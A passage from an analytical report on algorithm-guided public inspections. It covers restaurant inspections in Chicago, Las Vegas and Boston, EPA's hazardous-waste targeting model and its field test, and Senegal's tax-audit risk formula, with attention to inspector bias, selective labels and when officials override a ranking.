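It is unclear whether Chicago still uses its model. Kannan and colleagues described it as current policy in 2019, but the city had adopted a new food code in July 2018 that changed how it classified violations. The model predicted critical violations under the old food code, so the city would have had to match the old categories to the new ones or wait for enough new data to retrain it. A 2024 record from Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows that the model's public source code last changed in April 2019. The city may have continued with a private version or switched to something else.

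The Las Vegas health district's 2016 slides listed upgraded software and a full launch as the next steps for nEmesis, and Sadilek and colleagues reported that the district had won a federal grant to develop the system and deploy it across Nevada. It is also unclear whether this expansion happened and whether either city kept FINDER after the trial. One of the unnamed departments that Glaeser and colleagues interviewed had once used a Twitter algorithm and credited it with a 64% improvement, the same figure as in Las Vegas. The match suggests, but does not prove, that this department was the Las Vegas district. If it was, the district later let its inspectors ignore a newer tool's recommendations, and many of them did.

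## What recorded violations measure, and when departing from the ranking is justified

An override that finds fewer violations isn't always a mistake, because the ranking may predict the wrong thing. Boston's algorithms predicted the violations that inspectors would record, but the city wanted to prevent food poisoning, and recorded violations are an uncertain guide to where it will occur. Singh and colleagues cite a study from the Seattle area in which restaurants with worse inspection scores had more outbreaks, and another from Miami-Dade County that found no correlation.

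An inspector who departs from the ranking could therefore be correcting it, but only if she knows something about how it goes wrong and uses that knowledge to choose restaurants.

### How inspectors affect the record

An inspector's schedule affects how many violations she records. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, studied 12,017 food inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Lake County in Illinois and Camden County in New Jersey. Inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each additional inspection in a day, and 5.07% fewer when a visit was likely to run past the time they usually stopped work. They cited 1.51% more for each violation they had found at the previous establishment.

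Ibanez and Toffel attribute the decline in citations over the day to tiredness, and they checked that inspectors were not leaving cleaner places until later. They suggest that a dirty kitchen puts an inspector in a worse mood and leads her to expect problems at the next one. They also assume that inspectors sometimes miss violations but never invent them, so they interpret a drop in citations as violations that inspectors overlooked.

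These effects are fairly small. An inspector's fourth visit of the day would produce about 9% fewer citations than her first. The average inspection produced 2.42 citations, according to the *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, so the loss is about a fifth of a citation. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if the effects that reduce scrutiny disappeared and those that increase it doubled.

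Differences between inspectors can be larger. *Equity in the Bureaucracy* (Ho, 2017) analysed 58,594 routine inspections in King County, which includes Seattle. One inspector averaged 13.8 points for critical violations at restaurants where colleagues had averaged 11.5. New York assigns its inspectors at random, so strict ones should not end up with dirtier restaurants. *Consumer Reviews and Regulation* (2024) reports that the inspector's identity explained more of the variation in scores there than the restaurant's characteristics did.

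Inspectors agree more when they visit together. In nearly 400 joint visits in King County, two inspectors independently scored the same kitchen. They disagreed about at least one item in 60% of the visits, but their total scores were closely correlated. The records therefore reflect both hygiene and who did the inspecting.

### How a ranking learns strictness

A simple way to describe the mixture is:

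**recorded violations = actual violations × share that the inspector cites**

Suppose one restaurant has 10 violations and a strict inspector who cites 80% of them, while another has 14 violations and a lenient inspector who cites 40%. The inspectors record 8 and 5.6 violations, so a ranking based on past violations rates the cleaner restaurant as riskier. If the same inspectors return and nothing has changed, they will record the same numbers, and the ranking will appear correct.

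Ho describes this kind of targeting as circular. It sends more inspections to places that already have tough inspectors, while the greater danger may be the violations that lenient inspectors don't record.

In King County, a restaurant's past inspection score predicted its next score less well after the inspector changed. When the same inspector returned, a restaurant that had scored ten points worse than another in 2012 scored about three points worse in 2013. After the county moved inspectors to new areas, that difference fell to about two points for non-Asian restaurants. For Asian restaurants, the previous year's score no longer had a statistically significant relationship with the current one.

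Leaving the inspector out of the model does not fully remove the effect of inspectors' strictness on the ranking. Chicago's model used the inspector's group as a predictor. When Singh and colleagues retrained it without that predictor, the strictest group's restaurants still tended to come first, because other predictors were correlated with who inspected them. A better correction is to estimate each inspector's strictness from restaurants that several inspectors have visited, as Ho did, and adjust the records before building the ranking.

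### Whether strictness misled Boston's algorithms

Differences in inspectors' overall strictness probably had little effect on Boston's rankings, because the city ranked each ward separately and most wards had one inspector. If an inspector cites 40% of violations everywhere, all her records are too low by the same proportion, and the order within her ward stays the same.

Because inspectors rotate, a restaurant that opened after the last change of inspector has records only from the current one, while older restaurants also have records from her predecessors. If she is stricter than they were, newer restaurants will look worse by comparison. The algorithms did prioritise newer restaurants, but strictness could explain this across the city only if current inspectors were stricter than their predecessors in most wards.

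The trial itself provides stronger evidence. The same inspectors visited restaurants from all the lists, and they found 74% more weighted violations at restaurants chosen only by the data-rich algorithm than at restaurants chosen only by inspectors. Tiredness could not produce a gap that large. Ibanez and Toffel's estimate implies a difference of only about 10%, even if every inspector had visited the algorithm's choices first each day and her own fourth.

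An inspector can correct for differences in strictness by overriding the ranking to visit a restaurant whose clean record she knows came from a lenient colleague. She should then find more violations than the record predicts. Some of Boston's inspectors may have done this, but the restaurants they chose themselves had fewer violations on average than those the algorithms chose, so there is no sign that it was common.

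### Why the algorithms chose more ethnic restaurants

A ranking also changes which businesses bear the burden of inspection. In the 2019 Boston paper, Glaeser and colleagues reported that restaurants serving ethnic cuisine made up 31.9% of those on the inspectors' lists, 53.8% of those on the data-rich algorithm's and 54.2% of those on the data-poor algorithm's. A city that switched from the inspectors' lists to either algorithm's would therefore inspect about 70% more of these restaurants with the same number of visits. The paper does not list the cuisines counted as ethnic.

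Yelp reviews are unlikely to be the cause of the tilt, because the data-poor algorithm had the same tilt and used only the violations that Boston's inspectors had recorded. Inspectors had evidently cited many of these restaurants before, yet they put relatively few of them on their lists.

The past citations could reflect dirtier kitchens, harsher inspections or both. In King County, Ho found that nearly every inspector gave Asian restaurants worse scores than other restaurants, which he takes as strong evidence of a real difference in food-safety practices. But inspectors who were equally strict overall differed in how strictly they treated Asian restaurants. Ho points out that the data cannot show whether the stricter inspectors were biased against these restaurants or the more lenient ones were favouring them.

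The food code may also suit some cuisines badly. Ho mentions disputes in New York over inspectors who cited restaurants for the temperature of their kimchi, despite the acidity of the fermented dish. An inspector who understands the food might know that a restaurant's bad record consists mostly of such citations. If she instead visits a place with more dangerous faults, she protects customers better than she would by following the ranking. Skipping ethnic restaurants merely to avoid an accusation of discrimination would leave their customers less protected.

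Boston's trial cannot show whether inspectors made this distinction. The 2019 paper gives the share of ethnic restaurants on each list, but does not report it separately for the recommended restaurants that inspectors visited and those they skipped. Finding more violations at the restaurants the algorithms chose does not answer the question either, because if inspectors were too harsh on certain cuisines, that harshness would have raised the violation counts both in past records and during the trial.

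A second inspector who did not know the restaurant's record could help, though she might share the same bias. Glaeser and colleagues also conclude that managers who use such algorithms need to decide explicitly what fairness requires and build that into the system. The city could then apply one policy to every ward instead of leaving each inspector to work out her own.

### Bias in reviews and complaints

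Reviews can distort a ranking because some restaurants attract far more of them than others. Ho could match only about 6,000 of King County's 11,500 food establishments to Yelp. The 100 most-reviewed places accounted for more than a quarter of all reviews, and the most common number of reviews was zero. A 10% increase in an area's Asian population was associated with five to twelve fewer reviews per establishment. A department that inspected wherever reviewers reported problems would therefore tend to move inspectors out of areas with larger Asian populations.

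Customer complaints and reviews can push inspections in the opposite direction, towards Asian restaurants. In *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, Altenburger and Ho found that using consumer data to target inspections can disproportionately harm Asian restaurants. In an article for Food Safety News (2019), they describe matching more than 77,000 New York inspections with complaints about food poisoning, and more than 13,000 Seattle-area inspections with 152,000 Yelp reviews. Asian restaurants were more likely to attract complaints than other restaurants with the same inspection score. One reviewer wrote, "I expect all restaurants in Chinatown to be dirty."

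This comparison assumes the inspection scores are accurate. If inspectors were lenient towards Asian restaurants, customers could be complaining about real problems that the scores did not reflect. Altenburger and Ho think this unlikely, because customers see the dining room while most of the risk comes from the kitchen.

They also tested a statistical correction. The analyst includes the sensitive characteristic, such as cuisine, when fitting the model, so that other predictors do not act as substitutes for it. The model then makes predictions as if every restaurant had the average value of that characteristic. This works less well when the groups differ greatly in their other predictors, because the model has to make predictions for combinations that were rare in the data used to fit it.

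Reviews also miss many hazards. *Consumer Reviews and Regulation* compared Yelp reviews with New York inspections and found the reviews more informative about pests and food temperature than about workers' hygiene or building upkeep. Restaurants that were more visible on Yelp committed fewer of the violations that reviews reveal. Inspectors may therefore be most useful at restaurants with few reviews, or when checking for problems that customers cannot see.

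*Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (2026) proposes using reviews to trigger extra inspections in Santa Clara County, California. It tested the idea on 17 restaurants, eight of which had closed because of vermin. This sample is too small to show whether the method would treat different cuisines or neighbourhoods fairly.

In Boston, ranking each ward separately limited how far reviews could shift inspections between neighbourhoods. A city still worried about such shifts can leave reviews out without losing much predictive accuracy, since they added little when Altenburger and Ho reran the Seattle study.

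Dropping the ranking does not remove the bias, because customers' prejudices can also affect complaints, which Boston's inspectors had to respond to before, during and after the trial. Boxer, Hong and colleagues raise a similar concern about New York's building inspections. Most of these follow complaints from residents, and some residents are more likely than others to report a problem.

An inspector who overrides the ranking could correct for biased reviews by choosing a place that reviewers had overlooked, or by discounting complaints that did not fit the facts. For example, King County's intake nurse received about 150 calls during one E. coli outbreak, and fewer than 15 callers had symptoms consistent with it. Boston's inspectors had no such information about the recommended restaurants, because the docket did not show them the reviews or explain why a restaurant was listed.

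### Deterrence, teaching and required visits

Inspections can prevent violations at restaurants that inspectors have not yet visited, because owners know they might be next. An owner who cares only about money will fix a problem when

**chance of an inspection × fine > cost of the repair.**

Suppose a hypothetical restaurant needs a $300 repair and the fine for not making it is $1,000. If the owner thinks there is a 40% chance of an inspection, the expected fine is $400 and the repair is worth making. If a new ranking sends inspectors elsewhere and the chance falls to 20%, the expected fine is $200 and the owner leaves the problem alone. An owner whose chance of inspection rises from 20% to 40% now has reason to make the repair. The overall effect depends on how many owners there are of each kind, and it can't be determined by counting the violations inspectors find.

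A ranking based on past violations can also strengthen deterrence. Each recorded violation makes another inspection more likely, so owners have an extra reason to avoid violations. This works only if they know the city ranks restaurants this way.

Inspectors can also use visits to teach. A typical full-service restaurant in King County receives two routine inspections and one educational visit a year. Some inspectors there used interpreters or translated manuals to explain the rules, and this may prevent more illness than citing more violations. An inspector might reasonably skip a recommended restaurant to help a new owner who does not yet understand the food code.

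Boston's inspectors do not appear to have chosen restaurants in order to teach new owners. New restaurants presumably need the most teaching, but the inspectors tended to prioritise older ones. Following the data-rich algorithm would have served that purpose better.

The law may require visits to clean restaurants too. In 2014, King County inspected 99% of its highest-risk establishments at least once, so a ranking there would mainly have changed the order of visits. Boston inspected far fewer of its restaurants as often as it was supposed to, and following a ranking could have left low-ranked ones waiting even longer. An override would correct this if it sent an inspector to an overdue restaurant, but the trial found no clear reduction in delay or travel, and no shift towards more severe violations.

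Glaeser and colleagues acknowledge that deterrence and fairness matter, but report that the health departments they spoke to gave the highest priority to finding the restaurants most likely to have violations. That priority supports using violations as the main test of Boston's system, but it doesn't show that finding the most violations this month will prevent the most illness over several years.

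### Whether owners can predict a visit

Owners who can predict inspections may clean up only when one is due. Lab Manager's *Customer Reviews and Health Inspections Drive Consistent Good Hygiene at Restaurants* describes research suggesting that about 30% of New York restaurants become less hygienic within 90 days of certification. The researchers inferred this from the words in online reviews, so the figure's accuracy depends on how well customers judge hygiene.

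New York already inspects restaurants sooner after bad results. A restaurant that earns an A at its first inspection can expect the next round in about a year, while one with a very poor score can expect it in three to five months. Inspectors vary the timing to keep some surprise. A risk ranking could make visits easier to predict if owners learned that a clean record led to a long wait. But they would also need to know how neighbouring restaurants had scored, and visits on a fixed calendar would be even easier to predict.

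Inspectors can make inspections less predictable again by sometimes choosing restaurants ranked near the bottom. Those choices must also be hard to predict, so returning to a familiar group of restaurants would not help. Boston's inspectors tended to choose older businesses, and owners might eventually have noticed. The trial lasted only eight weeks and did not measure whether owners changed their behaviour in response to where inspectors went.

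## Hazardous-waste inspections at the US Environmental Protection Agency

In Boston, inspectors chose where to go, and in Chicago and Las Vegas, managers chose for them. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested a model for hazardous-waste inspections, agency staff picked half the sites and the model picked the other half. Inspectors found severe violations nearly twice as often at the model's sites. EPA now uses the model nationwide, but there is little evidence of how closely inspectors follow it.

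### Who inspects hazardous-waste sites

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 regulates hazardous waste from production to disposal. EPA has authorised 50 states and territories to enforce the law, and its regional offices oversee them and inspect some sites themselves. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Trends in Resource Conservation and Recovery Act State-Level Enforcement Data* (2026), EPA led only 8% of the 8,800 inspections of large generators between 2020 and 2024. A large generator is a factory, hospital or other site that produces at least 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month, or more than one kilogram of the most dangerous kinds.

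Under EPA policy, inspectors should visit a fifth of each state's large generators every year, so that they reach all of them within five years. A state that keeps to this schedule can use a risk ranking to visit the worst sites sooner, but not to skip the rest. In practice, states have more flexibility. EPA and the states inspected 81% of the 6,827 generators that the inspector general studied, and 15 states had permission to follow a different plan for at least a year. *Alternative Compliance Monitoring Strategies* (MacCartney, 2022) describes one such plan, under which a state can inspect as few as 10% of its large generators a year and use the time saved for other sites.

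### Building the model

The work began in 2015 with a pilot by Data Science for Social Good, a summer fellowship programme. EPA was then inspecting about 1,500 sites a year, or 4% of the total, and chose them using inspectors' knowledge and government priorities. The fellows linked the results of 15 years of inspections to records from other EPA programmes, because a site that breaks the air-pollution rules might also mishandle its waste. EPA's experts suggested further predictors, such as whether a site had under-reported how much waste it produced.

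The fellows considered predicting only serious violations, those that led to formal enforcement. About 30% of inspections found a violation, and 26% of those ended in formal enforcement. But reaching formal enforcement took a year and a half on average, so many recent offenders would have looked compliant in the data. The fellows therefore predicted whether an inspection would find any violation.

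The fellows judged the model by its hit rate among its highest-ranked sites, counting only as many as EPA had the staff to inspect. They projected that the model would help EPA prevent 960,000 tons of pollution a year instead of 340,000, which implies a hit rate nearly three times as high. They could calculate this only from sites that EPA had already inspected, and assumed that the others were similar.

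Researchers at the University of Chicago then built a version that predicts severe violations. *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting* (Greenstone, October 2018) reports that they trained it on data from 2000 to 2013 and tested it on inspections from 2014. The model gives each site a risk score based on its location, industry and record under several environmental laws. It found 50% more severe violations than EPA's own targeting had. *Are Inspections Going to Waste* (Meckel, 2019) reports the same gain from a model with nearly 10,000 variables. The researchers' own paper, *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment*, estimates a gain of 46% from past data.

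A ranking has more room to help if it focuses on severe violations, which are less common than violations overall. Of the 8,800 inspections that the inspector general counted, 53% found at least one violation, so even a perfect ranking could not have doubled that rate. EPA has an official category for the worst offenders, which includes chronic violators and sites that have exposed people or the environment to hazardous waste. It is unclear from the model's public summaries whether "severe" refers to this category.

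### Why past data did not persuade officials

EPA's officials "remained unconvinced" by the results on past data, according to the University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab, which ran the project. The lab does not give their reasons, but there was good reason for doubt because the data covered only about 2% of sites, which EPA had not chosen at random. The researchers acknowledge in their paper that the model's value for the other 98% was therefore unknown.

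This is the selective labels problem, and it could have biased the estimate in either direction. If inspectors had used private information to pick the worst sites, the model would do worse in the field than on past data.

But a test on past data also limits the model to sites that EPA had already thought worth inspecting. Suppose, in an invented example, that EPA has inspected 100 of 1,000 sites, and that 5% of both the inspected and the uninspected sites have very high risk scores. An analyst choosing 20 sites from past inspection records would find only 5 with very high scores and have to fill the other 15 places with lower-scoring sites. EPA, choosing from all 1,000 sites, would have 50 such sites to choose from, so all 20 could have very high scores. The model would then do better in the field than the past data suggested.

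### The field test

To settle the matter, the lab proposed a test between the model and the agency, which it calls a "horse race." A researcher from Chicago had joined EPA's headquarters in June 2017, and the team worked with the regional offices to run the test. EPA and the model each selected their highest-ranked sites from all the large generators eligible for inspection in a given year. Meckel reports that each selected half of the facilities to be inspected and that the test lasted several years.

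By October 2018, Greenstone had preliminary results in which inspectors found severe violations at 22% of the sites EPA chose and 40% of the sites the model chose. The paper reports a similar gain, with a hit rate 79% higher for the model's sites.

Several other figures are in circulation, and some mix up the two kinds of evidence. The often-quoted 82% seems to come from the preliminary results, because a rise from 22% to 40% is a relative increase of 82%. Greenstone's slides round this to 80%. The University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab's *Increasing Inspection Efficiency using Machine Learning* gives the 82% as "results to date", which also suggests an interim figure. The 79% comes from the paper itself and is the better one to use, though the difference hardly matters. If EPA's own hit rate was still 22%, a 79% gain would mean 39.4% for the model instead of 40%.

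EPA's inspection guidance, *Issuance of Revised Resource Conservation and Recovery Act Compliance Monitoring Strategy* (Dombrowski, 2021), gives yet another figure, crediting the field test with an increase of about 47%. This is so close to the 46% from past data that EPA probably mistook the earlier estimate for the field test's result. The guidance does not mention severity, so EPA may instead have been counting all violations. *Enforcement Targeting* (2022), an entry by ACT-IAC, an association of government and technology-industry members, repeats the 47% without mentioning a field test.

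| Increase in hit rate | Where it appears | What it most likely measures |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment* | Past data |
| 47% | Dombrowski; ACT-IAC | Past data, though EPA credits the field test |
| 50% | Greenstone; Meckel | Past data, earlier estimate |
| 79% | *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment* | Field test, the paper's result |
| 80% or 82% | Greenstone; University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab | Field test, preliminary results |

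### How far to trust the result

The field test avoids most of the selective labels problem because inspectors visited the model's sites as well as EPA's, so the researchers could see what inspectors found at sites EPA would normally have passed over. The model also did better in the field than on past data, so the sites EPA had been overlooking were evidently not much cleaner than their records suggested. The wider choice of sites could explain the improvement, but so could chance or differences between the years and facilities in the two tests.

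The researchers still trained the model on sites EPA had chosen to inspect, so it may miss kinds of violators that inspectors rarely visited. The test also provides no results for sites that neither side ranked highly.

The public summaries of the test omit the number of regions and inspections, which makes it harder to judge how reliable the result is. With 200 inspections in each group, the gap of 18 percentage points would have a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. With 50 in each group, the margin would be about 18 points, and chance could just about explain the gap. J-PAL's *Increasing the Efficiency of Climate and Air Quality Regulation through Machine Learning* calls the increase significant. If that means statistically significant, there were probably at least 50 inspections in each group.

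It is also unclear from the summaries whether inspectors knew which sites were chosen using the model. Inspectors who knew might have searched those sites more thoroughly, or less thoroughly if they wanted the agency's own choices to do better.

It is also unclear whether inspectors could decline a site. If they dropped sites the model had selected but that looked well run, the results from the remaining sites would make the model seem better than it was. Dropping a few closed or duplicate sites would matter much less.

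EPA staff also choose sites for reasons other than the likelihood of a violation, so their hit rate of 22% is an imperfect measure of how well they can spot violators. The agency's guidance tells them to consider large generators that nobody has ever inspected, sites that citizens have complained about and sites near vulnerable communities. Such a visit might be worthwhile even if the inspector finds nothing. On the other hand, staff who knew they were competing with a model might have chosen more carefully than usual, in which case the test would understate the gain over EPA's ordinary practice.

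Greenstone used the preliminary results to estimate what EPA would gain by using the model for all its hazardous-waste inspections. The agency had carried out about 1,190 in the 2017 fiscal year, so it could have found

1,190 × (0.40 − 0.22) = 214

more severe violators. Alternatively, it could have found the same number with 535 fewer inspections.

This estimate is probably too high. It assumes that the model's hit rate stays at 40% further down its list, where the sites are less risky, and that the model works equally well for every kind of site, although the test covered only large generators. The inspector general's figures imply that EPA led about 140 inspections of large generators a year between 2020 and 2024. Raising the hit rate by 18 percentage points would find about 25 more severe violators a year in those inspections. The true number could be higher, because the period included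 the pandemic and the figures leave out California and sites that did not consistently produce enough waste. Most of the potential gain still depends on the states, which lead the great majority of inspections.

### Reserving visits for the model

In the field test, half the visits went to the model's choices by design. With hit rates of 22% and 40%, the average over all the visits was

0.5 × 22% + 0.5 × 40% = 31%.

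The decision gain was therefore 9 percentage points, half the prediction gain of 18.

The result could have been quite different if EPA had added the model's sites to a list and let inspectors choose from it. Suppose the list held equal numbers of sites picked by the model and by inspectors, and inspectors visited their own picks about twice as often as the model's, as Boston's inspectors did. A third of the visits would then have gone to the model's sites, and the hit rate would have been 28%. If the list had held enough of the inspectors' own picks to fill all their time, the hit rate could have stayed at 22%.

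When an inspector skips a recommended site on an open list, she can spend the time on a site of her own choice. If the agency has reserved that visit for the model, she has to choose another site the model recommends. She can still avoid a site she knows has closed, but she can't reduce the model's share of her work. By reserving only half the visits, the agency gives up half the prediction gain, but inspectors can use the other half for sites the model misses or for purposes other than finding violations.

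This works only if someone checks that the reserved visits take place. Otherwise, an inspector could put them off until the end of the year, run out of time, and in effect have an open list.

### Whether inspectors use the model now

EPA planned to give states access to the model through its enforcement database after the field test. The University of Chicago lab reports that EPA decided to use the model nationwide and set up a National Targeting Center to offer such tools to regional and state regulators.

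The agency's own descriptions are less consistent. EPA's AI strategy, published in October 2025, still called enforcement targeting a "proof-of-concept model" (EPA, 2025). That description may have been out of date, because the strategy cites a list of the agency's AI projects retrieved in August 2024. EPA published a newer list in February 2026 and updated it that spring (EPA, *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*). According to the National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026), the ranking of large hazardous-waste generators was the only AI tool on the newer list that EPA both classed as high-impact and had put into use. The model was therefore still in use in spring 2026.

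Inspectors may not follow the model even though it is in use. EPA's 2021 guidance recommends combining it with inspectors' experience, skills and knowledge, which makes it a decision aid. The accounts of the national roll-out do not mention reserving any visits for sites the model recommends. They also do not report how many of those sites inspectors have visited, or the hit rate since the field test. The 79% gain measures the improvement possible when inspectors visit the recommended sites, and the gain in everyday use could be much smaller.

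*NEWMOA Hazardous Waste Virtual Meeting* (Abrahim-Petrie and Goldberg, 2022) gives some evidence of how states were choosing sites shortly before EPA issued the guidance. It records a July 2021 discussion among officials from seven north-eastern states. Connecticut looked for large generators that nobody had inspected in five or ten years, and New York gave priority to those without a visit in nine years. Vermont checked shipping records for sites that produced more waste than they had declared. In Massachusetts, staff drove around looking for new sites, read social media and tried to pick places that inspectors might find interesting.

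The notes do not mention the Chicago model. New Jersey was using a targeting platform run by EPA's regional office, and New York was learning to use it, though mainly to avoid inspecting the same sites as EPA. The notes do not explain how the platform ranked sites. They summarize a single meeting, and states may have changed their methods since.

EPA has most of the records it would need to measure how closely inspectors follow the model's ranking. Since June 2025 it has published data that link each inspection to the violations found and the enforcement that followed. If the agency has kept the model's old scores, it could work out how many visits went to high-scoring sites in each state and whether inspectors who departed from the ranking found more or fewer violations. Requiring states to follow the ranking would be harder, because EPA adopted a policy in December 2025 of deferring to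 authorised states in most enforcement work.

### The Clean Air Act trial

The same research group has proposed a trial to measure how inspectors respond when they can use a model's predictions but don't have to. J-PAL, a research centre that supports randomised trials of public policies, describes the plan in *The Robot Made Me Do It*. The trial concerns the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. In its spring 2023 funding round, J-PAL had listed a project to build the model for the trial. The researchers estimate that the model could almost double the rate at which inspectors detect violations.

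The trial would give inspectors the predictions in stages, so the researchers could compare those who receive them early with those still waiting, who would choose sites in the usual way. J-PAL's summary does not specify the number of stages or whether the researchers would randomise individual inspectors, offices or states. If inspectors in the two groups work together, early users could pass on what they learn, which would make the model's effect look smaller.

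The difference in detection rates between the groups would measure the decision gain directly. A small difference could mean that inspectors ignored the predictions or that the predictions were poor. To tell which, the researchers could check whether inspectors went to high-scoring sites and what they found there.

They also plan to survey and interview inspectors at the start and end of the trial to find out how their beliefs and methods change and what keeps them from using the model. In Boston, the only evidence of this kind was the reasons inspectors gave afterwards.

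The other outcomes would come from administrative records and satellite data. Satellites can detect some pollution at sites that nobody inspects, so the researchers could test whether better targeting makes the air cleaner as well as whether it finds more violations. Measuring pollution would also capture some of the deterrent effect, which a count of violations misses.

Two features of the trial could limit its findings. First, air-pollution inspectors also work to a schedule. According to MacCartney, they visit most major sources every two years, the very largest every three and certain smaller ones every five. Unless a state has permission to depart from the schedule, the model can mainly change the order of visits. Second, the trial will have no comparison group once every inspector has access, so it may end too soon to show whether inspectors lose interest, as the child-protection caseworkers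 lost interest in their risk scores after a few months.

J-PAL lists the trial as a full project in its winter 2026 funding round. The listing still described the trial as a proposal in late 2026 and gave no results.

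## Senegal and India: when officials choose better than the rule

In Boston and at the EPA, inspectors found more violations at the places an algorithm had picked than at the ones officials had picked. A tax audit experiment in Senegal had the opposite result. Inspectors chose half of the annual audit programme, and a risk-scoring formula determined the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the formula's audits than their own, and that the formula's audits detected 47% less evasion.

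An earlier version of the abstract by Bachas and colleagues put these figures at 18 points and 89%. The revised figures appear in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026). In a World Bank review with the same title as the paper, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reran the paper's analysis and reproduced every table and chart in the main text. Their check confirms the calculations, but it can't show whether inspectors kept complete records.

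### The formula

Until 2018, Senegal's inspectors chose every audit themselves. They used rules of thumb, such as avoiding firms with low sales or a recent audit. *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas 2018) argues that this discretion lets inspectors use their private information but leaves room for misjudgement, bias and corruption.

Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale*, an early version of the study, describe a formula with two kinds of indicator. A discrepancy is a conflict between a firm's tax declaration and third-party data, meaning records from customs, government payments or the firm's trading partners. For example, a firm might declare lower sales than its imports suggest. An anomaly is a difference between a firm and similar firms, such as an unusually low profit margin. The final version had four discrepancy indicators and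 six anomaly indicators, combined as follows:

**risk score = Σ over four years [ weight of the year × Σ ( weight of the indicator × its value ) ]**

A discrepancy has a value from 1 to 10, depending on its size. An anomaly has a value of 1 if the firm is in the most extreme tenth of its group. Suppose a firm has one discrepancy with a value of 8 and one anomaly. With invented weights of 2 for discrepancies and 1 for anomalies, its score for that year is 2 × 8 + 1 × 1 = 17. Recent years count slightly more than older ones.

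The researchers set the weights by judgement. They gave discrepancies more weight because a low profit may only mean a firm had a bad year or poor managers. They did not fit the weights to past audit results, partly because the administration had digitised few of them. They also wanted a formula inspectors could understand. Early on they tried a random forest, the method behind Boston's data-rich algorithm, and it predicted past evasion about as accurately as the formula's indicators.

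### How the experiment worked

The experiment covered two kinds of audit. In a full audit, a team of inspectors visits the firm and may request information for up to a year. In a desk audit, one inspector checks the firm's declarations from the office, and the firm may never know about it.

Inspectors proposed their cases first, without seeing the formula's selections. The researchers then ranked the firms in each tax office by risk score and took the same number from the top. For desk audits, they added some firms at random. A committee in the tax administration removed a few state-owned companies and some recently audited firms.

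Inspectors and the formula rarely chose the same firms. *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018), the public registration of the trial, lists 317 full audits for the first year, of which only 16 were on both lists. The overlap for desk audits was 33 out of 798. In 2019, the firms that inspectors chose had an average risk score of 175, compared with 156 for randomly chosen firms and 1,618 for the formula's choices, which suggests that the formula barely measured what inspectors were looking for.

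The same inspectors carried out all the audits, and their spreadsheets marked the cases they had not chosen themselves as "New methods". The label covered both desk audits chosen by the formula and those chosen at random, so inspectors could not tell the two apart. The researchers put each inspector's desk audits in random order, and the head of the administration urged staff to follow it, but nobody could force them to. The experiment did not change inspectors' pay or career prospects.

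### The audits inspectors did not carry out

The 2022 version includes counts of the audits that inspectors planned and started from 2018 to 2020. The researchers were still collecting results, so the counts are preliminary.

| Type of audit and how it was chosen | Planned | Started | Share started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, by inspectors | 533 | 304 | 57% |
| Full, by formula | 451 | 198 | 44% |
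| Full, added outside the plan | – | 419 | – |
| Desk, by inspectors | 1,658 | 396 | 24% |
| Desk, by formula | 1,708 | 300 | 18% |
| Desk, at random | 364 | 119 | 33% |
| Desk, added outside the plan | – | 2,071 | – |

The formula had a fixed share of the annual plan, about half, but supplied only 13% of the audits that inspectors started, because they could put planned cases aside and add others. Two thirds of the audits they started were not in the plan.

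The high rate for random desk audits is misleading, because there were none in 2020, when inspectors started few planned audits of any kind. In 2018 and 2019 together, inspectors started 50% of the desk audits they had selected themselves, 32% of those the formula selected and 33% of those selected at random. The formula's cases and the random ones carried the same label, so the similar rates suggest that inspectors were avoiding cases they had not chosen, rather than judging each case on its merits.

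Inspectors were more discerning about the formula's choices for full audits. When third-party data existed for a firm, they were only about 1 percentage point less likely to start an audit if the formula had chosen it. When there were no such data, the gap was 17 points. In the first year, the researchers gave inspectors the three main reasons for each full audit the formula had selected. Inspectors may have found a mismatch with customs records more convincing than an unusual profit margin.

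Inspectors also preferred large firms, which the formula selected less often. But in the 2022 version, they were less likely to start the formula's audits for firms of almost every size. Brockmeyer also reports in a 2024 abstract that the firms' observable characteristics cannot explain the difference.

### Less evasion detected

A planned audit can fail to detect evasion because nobody carries it out, or because the inspector finds little. The average for each method is

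**evasion found per planned audit = share carried out × average found when carried out.**

If inspectors carried out 57% of their own audits and 40% of the formula's, the formula's audits would detect 30% less per planned audit, even if each completed audit found just as much. The abstract doesn't specify whether the 47% shortfall includes audits that inspectors never did. If it does, completed audits from the formula found about a quarter less than the inspectors' own. If it covers only completed audits, the shortfall per planned audit was about 63%.

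Earlier versions also differ on how much less evasion inspectors found in the cases the formula selected. In 2022, Bachas and colleagues reported that these audits, once started, were 5 percentage points less likely to uncover evasion. The amounts detected did not differ significantly overall, though the first claim sent to a firm after a full audit was about 32% lower in the formula's cases. In 2024, Brockmeyer described the amounts as similar. No version reports that audits of the formula's cases detected more evasion than audits of the inspectors' own, so the direction of the shortfall is more certain than its size.

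Part of the shortfall comes from firm size. In 2019, the firms inspectors chose had average declared sales of 463 million CFA francs a year, compared with 290 million for those the formula chose. Evasion as a share of sales was not significantly different, so inspectors recovered more money by auditing bigger firms. That suits an administration trying to raise revenue, but inspectors almost never chose firms that declared under 16 million francs, so a firm that hid most of its sales could escape their attention. The formula used low declared sales as a warning sign and selected some of these firms.

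Inspectors may also have worked harder on the cases they chose. In 2019, they spent an average of 41 days on each of these and 19 days on each case the formula selected. Larger firms and a different mix of full and desk audits could explain some of the difference. If the rest reflects effort, the 47% is partly a measure of how thoroughly inspectors searched rather than how well they chose.

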